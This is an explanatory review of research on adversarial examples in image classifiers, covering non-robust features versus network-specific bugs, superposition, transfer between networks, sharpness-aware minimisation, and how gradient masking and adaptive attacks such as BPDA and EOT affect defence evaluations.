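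After training on shifted labels, the new network gave 43.7% of the test images their true class and 16.2% the shifted class, so it had relied more on the faint patterns than on what the pictures show. Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the experiment with alterations made on an adversarially trained network. This time 5.8% of the images got their true class and 65.5% the shifted class. That fits their account, since an adversarially trained network should make little use of non-robust features.

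The result also answers Goh's worry about mixed features. An attack on a mixed feature would have reversed only its useless part. The new network would then have paired the predictive part with the wrong label and failed on real images, but it did not.

Medical images show a similar pattern. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-label version on five datasets. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the new network scored 59.24%, where guessing would give 11%. Adversarial training, which discourages networks from using such features, reduced accuracy on the same dataset from 88.55% to 76.08%. But on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images, the adversarially trained network scored 45.78% and the ordinary one 24.89%. Non-robust features can mislead a network even when nobody has altered the image, and *Natural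 Jammers* (2026) identifies such test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones.

### Robust feature leakage

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the networks trained on wrong labels might have learned from robust features after all. Suppose a robust feature has the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature at first does not predict the label, because half of the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs. The attack then raises the feature by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog". Now the feature predicts the label slightly, and nothing else in the data contradicts it, so a network can learn from it.

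This cannot happen with shifted labels. If every dog gets the label "cat", the attack raises the feature from −1 to −0.9, which still indicates a dog. Anything the network learns from this feature will lower its accuracy on the original test set.

Goh measured the leakage with ten features whose robustness can be proved with a formula, taken from a simple linear classifier. A linear model that used only these features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on random labels and 6.81% after training on shifted ones. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the ImageNet result, whereas the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. Measured against the CIFAR-10 total, leakage accounts for at least about a quarter of the accuracy above guessing, and more complex robust features might account for more.

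The objection therefore weakens the 63.3% result but not the 43.7% result, and Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the 43.7%. The objection also applies to the medical study, because Mouton and colleagues used only random labels.

### Adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern

PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, so it tends to add whatever the network associates with that class. When it turns a dog into an aeroplane, for instance, it may make the picture bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that avoids such patterns. It uses the network under attack, f, and ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ with the same design and training images but different random starting parameters. For an image of class y, it looks for an x′ within the budget that minimises

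L(f, x′, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y).

Lowering the loss of f moves its prediction towards the wrong class, while lowering the average loss of the other ten networks keeps their predictions correct. A pattern that real aeroplanes have would fool all eleven networks, so the attack has to use something that fools only f.

Nakkiran compared this attack with PGD on CIFAR-10, using ten steps and a budget of 8/255 for both. The comparison included transfer, or how well adversarial examples made for one model fool another. Nakkiran tested this on a newly trained network that the attack had not used. Nakkiran also repeated the experiment with shifted labels.

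| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on shifted labels: accuracy on the true classes | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on shifted labels: accuracy on the shifted classes | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The non-transferring examples fooled the attacked network almost every time, but a network trained on them learned to call dogs frogs and learned nothing about the real classes. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this, with accuracies of 7.8% for shifted labels and 11.3% for random ones, about what guessing would give. They call such examples adversarial bugs, meaning that they exploit a flaw in one trained network without adding or removing a predictive pattern. They expect most real examples to lie between the two extremes.

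Nakkiran's PGD figures also show that the strength of the original effect depends on the set-up. At 8/255, the network trained on PGD examples learned more from the visible content (40.4%) than from the faint patterns (23.7%). With a Euclidean budget of 2.5, it learned slightly more from the faint patterns (33.2%) than from the visible content (27.3%). In both cases the network recognised real classes well above chance, so the patterns exist, but networks do not always learn more from them than from the visible content.

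A second experiment shows that ordinary training can produce adversarial examples even when the data contain no fragile features. The task is to tell all-black squares from all-white ones, with pixel values near −1 and +1. Each pixel has noise of up to 0.1 either way, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve this task even if an attacker may move every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a common image network, on 10,000 such squares until it matched 99.9% of the training labels. Changes of 0.01 were then enough to fool it on almost every test square.

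The wrong labels cause the loss of robustness. To match them, the network has to output "black" for particular white squares that are distinguishable from the others only by their pixel noise. Its decision boundary therefore bends sharply around single training images. After one pass through the training data, the boundary did not yet bend this way, and the network was still robust.

### Is the definition empty?

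Nakkiran calls the definition of non-robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' paper vacuous because even the black and white squares have such features. For any robust feature, one can construct another that has the same value on every image that can occur and the opposite value on every other image. The new feature predicts the class equally well, but a tiny change that takes an image outside the range of possible ones reverses it. This works for practically any dataset, so one can't learn anything about the data from the existence of non-robust features in this formal sense. Their existence depends on which functions one counts as features.

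Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing a network's flaws will therefore not remove all its adversarial examples. They welcomed Nakkiran's squares as a demonstration of adversarial examples that come from flaws instead. They did not directly answer the charge of vacuity, but in reply to Goh they agreed that a more precise definition is still needed and argued that the experiments establish more than the definition does.

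That defence is fair, because an invented feature that reverses outside the range of real images would not help a new network recognise real frogs, and the experiment with shifted labels shows that the patterns PGD adds do help. The experiment is better evidence for useful non-robust patterns than the formula is. But the original paper's title is too strong, since Nakkiran's attack found bugs for nearly every image on the same kind of network. Nakkiran concludes that the answer depends on how one searches for adversarial examples, because PGD finds features even though bugs are also abundant. How far the attacker may change the image matters too.

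### Superposition: more features than dimensions

Neither explanation covers how a network stores its features. Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, and many researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer that outputs 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold more than 20 features if their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. Superposition works as long as few features are present at once, because then the overlaps rarely matter.

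Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that the network reads for feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is the interference. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and an attacker activates each of them with a strength of 0.1. Each one adds only 0.01, but together they add 1, as much as if feature j were fully present. The arithmetic resembles that of the 10,000 signals, except that here the weakness lies in how the network stores its features and need not lie in the data.

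Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on 30 toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each one is present less often, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition through the training data. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to attacks with a budget of 10% of the average input length. When the attack was computed from the known overlaps between features, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, leaving fewer features per dimension.

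Superposition does not fully determine vulnerability, even in these toy networks. Vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. Both the number of overlaps and their arrangement seem to matter.

For real networks the evidence is less direct, because nobody knows their true features or can adjust their superposition. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to approximate a layer's output as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. On ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed the layers of the more robust networks more accurately with the same number of features, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that images altered by PGD activated an average of 351 dictionary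 features in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for clean images. Interference would produce such an increase, but the autoencoder may also need more features to describe inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Results in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) contradict the simple version of this account. The paper also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how many features a layer effectively uses per neuron. Adversarial training sometimes raised this number while making the network more robust. This happened on simple tasks for which the network had spare capacity; the number fell when the task was complex or the network small. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, robustness should not increase along with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also cautions that a formula for attacking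 overlapping features does not by itself show that superposition is the source of the vulnerability.

### Whether superposition replaces the other explanations

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition to non-robust features. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap. The test used the same kind of toy network, with 30 strong features (scaled up by a factor of 6) to represent robust ones and 70 weak features (scaled down to a fifth) to represent non-robust ones. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

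The experiment's design made this close match likely. The attack could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input length, which is several times the largest value a weak feature can take. It could therefore erase or fake any of the 70 weak features, so a network that had to reconstruct its input under attack had little to gain from storing them. The toy network also has no classes to predict, so "non-robust" here means only "weak". Elimadi acknowledges that the set-up is an approximation and that the chain still needs testing on real networks. Bereska and colleagues found that some networks gained features through adversarial training, which suggests that the chain will not hold for all real networks.

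Stevinson and colleagues claim more cautiously that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only possible cause. They built an artificial task in which the true class of every altered input can be calculated. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial example. When it had fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded. The changes that PGD found then pointed in almost the same direction as the best attack calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction).

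Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that makes such a network classify a truck as a car also changes the scores of unrelated classes, for instance by raising "ship" and lowering "horse". The overlaps between the classes predicted these side effects well when the layer was narrow. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.81 with three dimensions and 0.16 with ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded on the networks with ten dimensions, so overlap between the classes explains little about those attacks. Overlap between features in earlier layers might explain more, but the study focused mainly on the final layer.

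Superposition mostly complements the other two explanations. It concerns how a network stores patterns in the data, and a non-robust feature is one such pattern, so both can contribute to the same adversarial example. The one real disagreement is over what makes a feature robust. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as robust or non-robust by how it responds to changes in the image. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and fragile in a network that does not. If they are right, changing how networks store features could remove some adversarial examples without losing any useful features.

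Superposition explains the experiment on shifted labels less well. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but did not test, that adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of useful features and that a new network learns from these. However, a pattern that overlaps with "frog" only inside the attacked network would not help a new network to recognise real frogs unless real frogs show it too. In that case, the pattern is a predictive feature of the data, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed.

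### Why adversarial examples transfer

Ilyas and colleagues explain that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar images tend to learn the same non-robust patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern fools both networks. To test this, they used a ResNet-50 to make the images with shifted labels, then trained five network designs on them. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs are a small sample, but Nakkiran's attack fits the same trend, because its examples don't transfer and a new network trained on them learns nothing.

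Stevinson and colleagues propose that superposition explains why attacks transfer between networks. In their artificial task, they varied how often features occurred together in the training data. When the features were independent, networks with different starting parameters arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred together in pairs, 33% transferred. When the data fixed the whole arrangement, 98% transferred. The best attack depends only on how the features overlap, so it is the same for any two networks with the same overlaps.

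Both explanations trace transfer back to the training data, which makes them hard to tell apart in real networks. But non-robust features seem to depend on the training objective as well as on the images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares networks trained with different objectives, such as classifying images or filling in missing parts of them. Adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks with different objectives, and non-robust features that were useful for one objective were not useful for the others.

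Adversarial training also affects transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that changes to pictures designed to fool adversarially trained networks fool other networks more widely than changes designed to fool standard ones. Standard networks tend to rely on small, localised parts of the picture, so changes aimed at these parts fool few other networks. Adversarially trained networks rely more on meaningful parts of the picture, which other networks use too.

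Transfer matters for evaluation because an evaluator without access to a model's gradients may test it with adversarial examples made on a different model. Such a test can reveal weaknesses that the two models share, but it will almost never reveal a flaw that only one of them has. Nakkiran's examples fooled the network they were made for 98.6% of the time and a new network of the same design 0.8% of the time. That 0.8% would not reflect any flaws specific to the new network.

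## How the size of the change affects which weakness is exploited

If an adversarial example fools one network but not newly trained copies of it, it probably exploits a flaw that only that network has. Crawford and colleagues used this idea to sort the examples that an ordinary attack finds into those that change predictive patterns in the image and those that are adversarial bugs, which Nakkiran had shown an attack can be designed to find. The proportion of each depended heavily on the perturbation budget.

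### Comparing the attacked network with its copies

The method starts from an adversarial example that has already fooled the network under attack:

1. Train four more copies of the network, with the same design, data and training method but different random starting parameters.
2. Run the copies on the original image and average the probabilities they give to each class.
3. Do the same with the altered image.
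4. Calculate the distance between the two averaged lists of probabilities.
5. Divide it by the average distance between the copies' outputs on unaltered images of the two classes involved, the original one and the wrong one.

In symbols, with f̃ for the averaged output of the copies:

score = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x′) ) / average of JS( f̃(x₁), f̃(x₂) )

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and x₁ and x₂ are unaltered images of the original class and the wrong class. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and largest when no class has a nonzero probability in both. The division corrects for confidence, because more confident networks produce larger distances.

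A score near 0 marks an adversarial bug, since the copies give almost the same output as before. A score near 1 means that their output has changed about as much as it would for a real picture of the wrong class. Suppose the copies give every dog photograph 98% "dog" and 2% "cat", and every cat photograph the reverse, and an attack makes the original network classify a dog as a cat. The score is about 0.05 if the copies give the altered picture 96% "dog", and about 0.90 if they give it 10% "dog".

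Low-scoring examples should contain few patterns that a new network can learn from, as the training experiments with non-transferring examples found. Crawford and colleagues added a second check. During training, they randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the images, which teaches a network to rely on patterns that survive these changes. They then applied the same random changes to two sets of adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255. Of the ordinary PGD examples, 95.1% still produced the attack's target class, compared with only 3.9% of the examples built not to transfer, 85.7% of which returned to their true class.

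This suggests a way to sort adversarial examples with less computation, by applying random changes and seeing which examples stop working. The method needs no extra copies of the network, but Crawford and colleagues point out that the result depends on how strong the random changes are.

### What PGD finds at small and large budgets

In the main experiment, Crawford and colleagues attacked two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one trained adversarially at 8/255. They ran 100 steps of PGD towards a chosen wrong class and scored every successful example. The table shows the share of these examples that scored below 0.05. The last column combines this share with the number of images the attack succeeded on, using clean accuracies of 94.1% and 87.8%, so it is approximate.

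| Training | Budget | Robust accuracy | Successful examples scoring below 0.05 | Such examples per 100 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 14 |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 29 |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 10 |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | fewer than 1 |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 29.8% | 3 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 26.1% | 7 |
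| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 18.1% | 13 |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2 |

On both networks, the share of low-scoring examples falls as the budget grows. Their number rises at first, because the attack breaks many more images, and then falls too. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a bug often requires a smaller change than exploiting a predictive pattern, and that PGD tends to exploit predictive patterns once the budget is large enough to alter them. They find this unsurprising, since these patterns shape the loss throughout training and the attack follows the gradient of the loss.

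The bugs that PGD found at 1/255 are still there at 8/255, but PGD almost stops returning them. A standard run keeps moving the image towards the target class after the first wrong answer, and a larger limit lets it add more of the patterns that the copies also respond to. Crawford and colleagues used Nakkiran's kind of attack, which penalises any change that fools the copies. At 16/255 it still reached its target on 98.1% of images, so bugs were available for nearly all of them.

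PGD's output therefore doesn't show every weakness a network has. If an evaluator scores the examples from a run at 8/255 and finds no bugs, the result shows only which weakness PGD exploits most readily at that budget. The network may still have bugs, and testing for them requires smaller budgets or an attack designed to find them.

In the table, 26.1% of the successful examples against the adversarially trained network at 8/255 scored below 0.05, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary one. PGD can already reach the ordinary network's predictive patterns at this budget, while many of the adversarially trained network's remain out of reach, so bugs make up more of that network's few failures. The higher percentage does not show that adversarial training creates bugs. At 5/255, PGD found about 3 low-scoring examples per 100 images on the adversarially trained network and about 10 on the ordinary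 one.

Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against both weaknesses. Their results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, support this more clearly. At a budget of 5/255, 5.2% of the successful examples against the adversarially trained network scored below 0.05, compared with 13.6% for the ordinary network. However, the attack succeeded on far fewer images against the adversarially trained network.

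### Sharpness-aware minimisation as a test case

Each image an attack breaks lowers robust accuracy by the same amount, whichever weakness the attack used, so a defence can raise the score by removing only one of the two weaknesses. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020 to improve accuracy on unaltered images, seems to do this.

SAM looks for parameters whose loss stays low even when the parameters change slightly. Its aim resembles that of adversarial training:

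minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ + v, x, y) over all v no longer than ρ ]

In the inner maximum, SAM changes the parameters θ by a vector v, whereas adversarial training changes the image. At each training step, SAM moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss most steeply and calculates the gradient there. It then returns to the starting point and updates the parameters with that gradient. This leads the network to a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the parameters increase the loss only slightly.

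Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that SAM also makes networks more robust. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255 was 37.9% after ordinary training and 51.2% after SAM with ρ = 0.3, while clean accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.4%. Adversarial training gave 81.8% robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy to 84.5%. They suggest SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more.

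Their explanation is that SAM makes a network rely more on robust features. When a layer multiplies its input x by a parameter matrix W, changing either one alters the product Wx, so a network that tolerates one kind of change may tolerate the other. They also analyse a simple classifier with one robust feature and many weak, fragile ones. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training with budget ε multiplies the robust feature's relative weight by η/(η − ε), where η is the average strength of a fragile feature. This doubles the weight when ε is half of η. SAM multiplies it by about 1 + (2/3)ε², where ε now limits the change to the parameters, so ε = 0.1 gives an increase of less than 1%. The predicted effect is in the right direction but looks too small to account for a gain of 13 points.

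Crawford and colleagues tested the explanation with their copies, all of which they also trained with SAM.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Ordinary training | SAM (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% |
| Robust accuracy at 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| Robust accuracy at 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Successful examples scoring below 0.05, at 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% |
| Successful examples scoring below 0.05, at 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% |
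| Average change needed to alter shared features | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The last row comes from a minimum-norm attack that took its gradients from the four copies and counted as successful only when it fooled the original network. Such an attack has to exploit whatever the networks have in common. It needed an average change of 0.013 of the full colour range (about 3/255) with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 (about 13/255) on the adversarially trained network. If SAM had taught the network more robust features, the figure should have risen. On SVHN it fell slightly with SAM, from 0.021 to 0.019.

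The counts of broken images also support this. At 1/255, PGD broke about 28 of every 100 test images on the ordinary network, 14 of them with low-scoring examples. Assuming SAM left clean accuracy about the same, PGD broke about 15 on the SAM network, only one of them with a low-scoring example. The number broken in other ways stayed at about 13 or 14, so the drop in bugs can account for the whole gain in robust accuracy.

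At 3/255 the number of low-scoring examples also fell sharply, from about 29 to about 7 per 100 images, but robust accuracy rose by less than 4 points. PGD still succeeded on most of the images it had previously broken with bugs, because a budget of 3/255 is often large enough to change shared features instead. Removing bugs therefore improves robust accuracy only where the budget is too small for the attack to succeed through shared features.

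The choice of budget therefore matters when testing a new defence. In their CIFAR-10 tests, Zhang and colleagues limited changes to 1/255 per colour value, or to a Euclidean length of 32/255 (about 0.13). Crawford and colleagues found that altering shared features took about 3/255 per colour value, or a Euclidean length of 0.38, on average. A defence that removes only bugs looks best at budgets as small as Zhang's. Testing it at several larger budgets would have shown at what point the protection fails.

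One plausible reason SAM removes bugs in particular is that the loss changes sharply around them. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around individual examples while changing the pixels in two random directions. The bug they show lies in a narrow pit, so a small random change is enough to restore the right answer. Around an example that changes shared features, the loss is about as smooth as around an ordinary photograph. The plots don't prove the connection, because SAM flattens the loss with respect to the parameters, not the pixels.

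### Why training on "robust" images falls short

The same measure is relevant to a dispute about why ordinary training on the "robust dataset" of Ilyas and colleagues produces much less robustness than adversarial training does.

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, argue that much of the apparent robustness was not real. They trained four kinds of network on a robust version of CIFAR-10 and attacked them with changes of size 8/255. A simple convolutional network's accuracy was 52.9% under 20 steps of PGD but 0.0% under AutoAttack. The other three scored between 7% and 35% under PGD and less than 0.5% under AutoAttack. The networks were extremely confident on nearly all test images, and their gradients had almost vanished on the images they classified correctly, so PGD had no useful direction to follow.

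*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* points out that these networks were trained without data augmentation (random crops, flips and the like), and reports that the choice of augmentation makes a large difference. Its own networks did better when the Euclidean length of the change was limited to 0.5, with 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, not far from the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD. Useless gradients therefore explain some but not all of the reported robustness.

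When the budget allowed each colour value to change by up to 4/255, however, training on the robust images gave little protection. Networks trained on them with class labels kept 3.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and those trained without labels, by matching different versions of the same picture, kept 0.2%. The paper infers that networks must have another weakness that does not come from the data and that robust features do not remove.

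Crawford and colleagues conclude that the return of fragile features explains the gap, not adversarial bugs, although bugs would fit that description. When they attacked a network trained on robust images at 8/255, only 6.4% of the successful examples scored below 0.05. They find support in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), which describes robust and non-robust features as entangled.

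The figure at 8/255 is weak evidence for this, because PGD finds few bugs at that budget even on networks that have many. The results at smaller budgets are better evidence. At 3/255, the network trained on robust images had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 83.2% for the adversarially trained one. Of the successful examples, 27.8% scored below 0.05, which is about 12 per 100 test images. If all of those had failed, the network's robust accuracy would still have been only about 54%. At 5/255, the same adjustment would raise its robust accuracy from 9.3% to about 26%, compared with 78.8% for the adversarially trained network.

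So *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* is right that these networks have a weakness besides fragile features, but that weakness seems to account for less of the gap than Crawford and colleagues' explanation does.

### How well the measure separates the two weaknesses

All of these results depend on the assumption that networks trained from different starting points learn the same features. Crawford and colleagues base it partly on *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022). That study drew planes through sets of three CIFAR-10 images and compared the predictions of separately trained networks at 2,500 points on each plane. Two ResNet-18 networks agreed at 83.7% of the points, two vision transformers at 75.1%, and two MLP-Mixer networks at 66.5%.

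Agreement of 84% is fairly high, but it was measured on planes that pass through real photographs and blends of them. Attacks move images in directions in which real photographs do not vary, and separately trained networks may agree much less there. The assumption is doubtful for transformers and MLP-Mixers even near real images. If an attack changes a predictive pattern that the copies have not learned, the measure will wrongly count the result as a bug. Crawford and colleagues accept that the assumption will fail for some designs and datasets, especially where performance varies a lot between training runs.

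SAM complicates the comparison further because it makes separately trained networks more alike. Somepalli and colleagues found that it raised the agreement between ResNet-18 networks from 83.7% to 87.2%. Adversarial examples might therefore fool the copies more often, and so score higher, even if the number of bugs has not fallen.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the results in *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023). Gubri and colleagues made adversarial examples on SAM-trained networks and tested them on networks with ordinary training. SAM improved transfer by up to 28.8 percentage points over early stopping, a common technique for making attacks transfer better. Closer agreement among SAM-trained networks cannot explain this gain, since the target networks had not used SAM. Gubri and colleagues also observed that as ordinary training continues, networks settle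 into sharper regions of the loss and their adversarial examples transfer less, as expected if late training adds flaws specific to each network.

High scores are harder to interpret than low ones. The measure is based on the assumption that an attack changed a predictive pattern in the data if it fools all the copies, but the networks may instead share a flaw. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different starting points and compared how the directions for the ten classes overlapped in the final layer. The correlation between networks was 0.99 when that layer had two dimensions and 0.80 when it had ten. An attack that exploits these overlaps could fool every copy without adding anything that real images of the wrong class contain.

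The features that the copies share also depend on their training task. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tested images from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, that contained only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier. Classifiers trained on these images reached 65% of their normal accuracy, while networks that learned by matching versions of the same picture reached 7% of theirs. Copies trained by matching would probably respond less to changes in the classifier's fragile features, so many examples that now score near 1 might score much lower. It is therefore safer to read a high score as "shared by networks trained in the same way" than as "present in the data".

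Most examples probably lie between a bug and a changed feature, so any threshold is partly arbitrary. Crawford and colleagues report thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 without arguing for any of them. All three are strict. In the invented example, if the copies' confidence in "dog" falls from 98% to 92%, the score is about 0.13, although the attack is still far from fooling the copies. (This assumes the usual definition of the Jensen–Shannon distance, which includes a square root. Without it, the score would be about 0.02.) The share of examples below 0.10 may therefore understate how many fail to transfer, and it would be wrong to count all the rest as changed features.

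The trend across budgets is more reliable than any single percentage. It appears at all three thresholds on CIFAR-10, and the pattern is similar for ordinary networks on SVHN, where 22.3% of successful examples score below 0.05 at 3/255 and 0.7% do at 16/255. But both datasets contain small images in ten classes, both networks are ResNets, and every score comes from targeted PGD with cross-entropy. An untargeted or minimum-norm attack might produce a different mixture.

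Using a targeted attack also makes the robust accuracies look high. Crawford and colleagues measured 66.5% for an ordinary network at 1/255, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 37.9% with an untargeted attack of only ten steps. An untargeted attack has more ways to succeed because it accepts any wrong class. The networks also differ, though, so the attack may not explain the whole gap.

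## Why an attack can fail when adversarial examples exist

An attack can miss adversarial examples because it accepts only one wrong class. It can also miss them because the gradient is useless, the loss rewards something other than a wrong answer, the attack leaves out part of the defence, the search stops too early or the code contains a mistake.

### Gradients that give no useful direction

Gradient masking leaves PGD with no useful direction to follow, even though adversarial examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by how a defence is built, and they distinguish three kinds.

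Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the computation contains jumps or unstable arithmetic. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10 before classifying the image. Raising a value from 101 to 102 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. Yet raising the value from 101 to 106 changes the classifier's input from 100 to 110.

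Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they run. Suppose the slope for one colour value is 0.2 on average, but the random choices add noise with a standard deviation of 1. The gradient from a single run then has the right sign only 58% of the time.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when an image passes through many computations in a row, because the overall slope is the product of the slopes at each stage. Over 100 stages, the product is about 10⁻³⁰ if each slope is 0.5 and about 10³⁰ if each slope is 2.

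Athalye and colleagues used a different remedy for each kind. Against shattered gradients they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence to get its answer, but calculates the gradient as if the troublesome step were a smooth function that does roughly the same thing. Many defences clean up the image with a function g before the classifier f receives it, and g changes the image only a little. The simplest substitute for g is then a function that changes nothing, which gives

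gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x).

In the rounding example, a value of 104 reaches the classifier as 100. If the classifier's loss rises with this value, the attack increases the value from 104, and when it reaches 106, the classifier receives 110. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps. The substitute must be used only to calculate the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the model's answer, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

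Against randomness they averaged the gradient over several runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

gradient of the average of f(t(x)) ≈ (1/n) · Σ gradient of f(tᵢ(x)),

where t₁ to tₙ are n random draws of the defence's transformation. In the example above, averaging 100 runs cuts the noise from 1 to 0.1, and the sign is then right about 98% of the time.

The third remedy, reparameterisation, avoids the long computation. Some defences replace each image with a similar one that a generator h can produce. The attacker can search over the generator's inputs z instead of images. An ideal defence leaves the image h(z) unchanged, so the attack needs only the gradient of f(h(z)).

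### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, within each paper's own threat model.

One of the six, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. Its developers had written an attack for such stepped inputs, which left the CIFAR-10 classifier with 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp when they calculated the gradient, and the accuracy fell to 0%.

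Another defence randomly resizes each image and adds a random border, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its developers called an attack on many combinations "computationally impossible" and measured 32.8% accuracy under an attack on a small fixed set. EOT can draw a new sample at every step, so it does not need to go through all the combinations, and it reduced the accuracy to 0%.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one. Its developers thought this computation was too long for anyone to attack end to end. They claimed 46% accuracy, but BPDA reduced it to 9%.

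Defense-GAN, the defence that was partially broken, replaces each handwritten digit with the closest image its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, so a perfect version of the defence would not stop them. The real version searches imperfectly for the closest image and often disturbs these examples. The best attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. It is unclear how much of the remaining 55% is due to robustness and how much is due to the imperfect search, which nobody has yet got around.

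### Thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020

Developers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences and circumvented all of them. They write that nearly all of the original papers included an adaptive attack, but they describe four that did not. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random. But they reported every defence they picked, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results.

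One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to break the gradient. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest signals (the top 10% in the strongest version) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals a layer keeps, making the output jump. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the class scores for changes of up to 0.1% of the colour range around an unaltered image, they saw nearly flat stretches separated by jumps.

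An invented example shows why the gradient doesn't help here. Suppose that, as one colour value rises, the loss falls by 0.1 over each stretch of length 0.01 and then jumps up by 0.3. The slope is −10 almost everywhere, so PGD lowers the value to try to increase the loss. But raising the value by 0.1 crosses ten jumps and increases the loss by 2, an overall slope of +20. An attack can find this overall slope by comparing the loss at points far enough apart.

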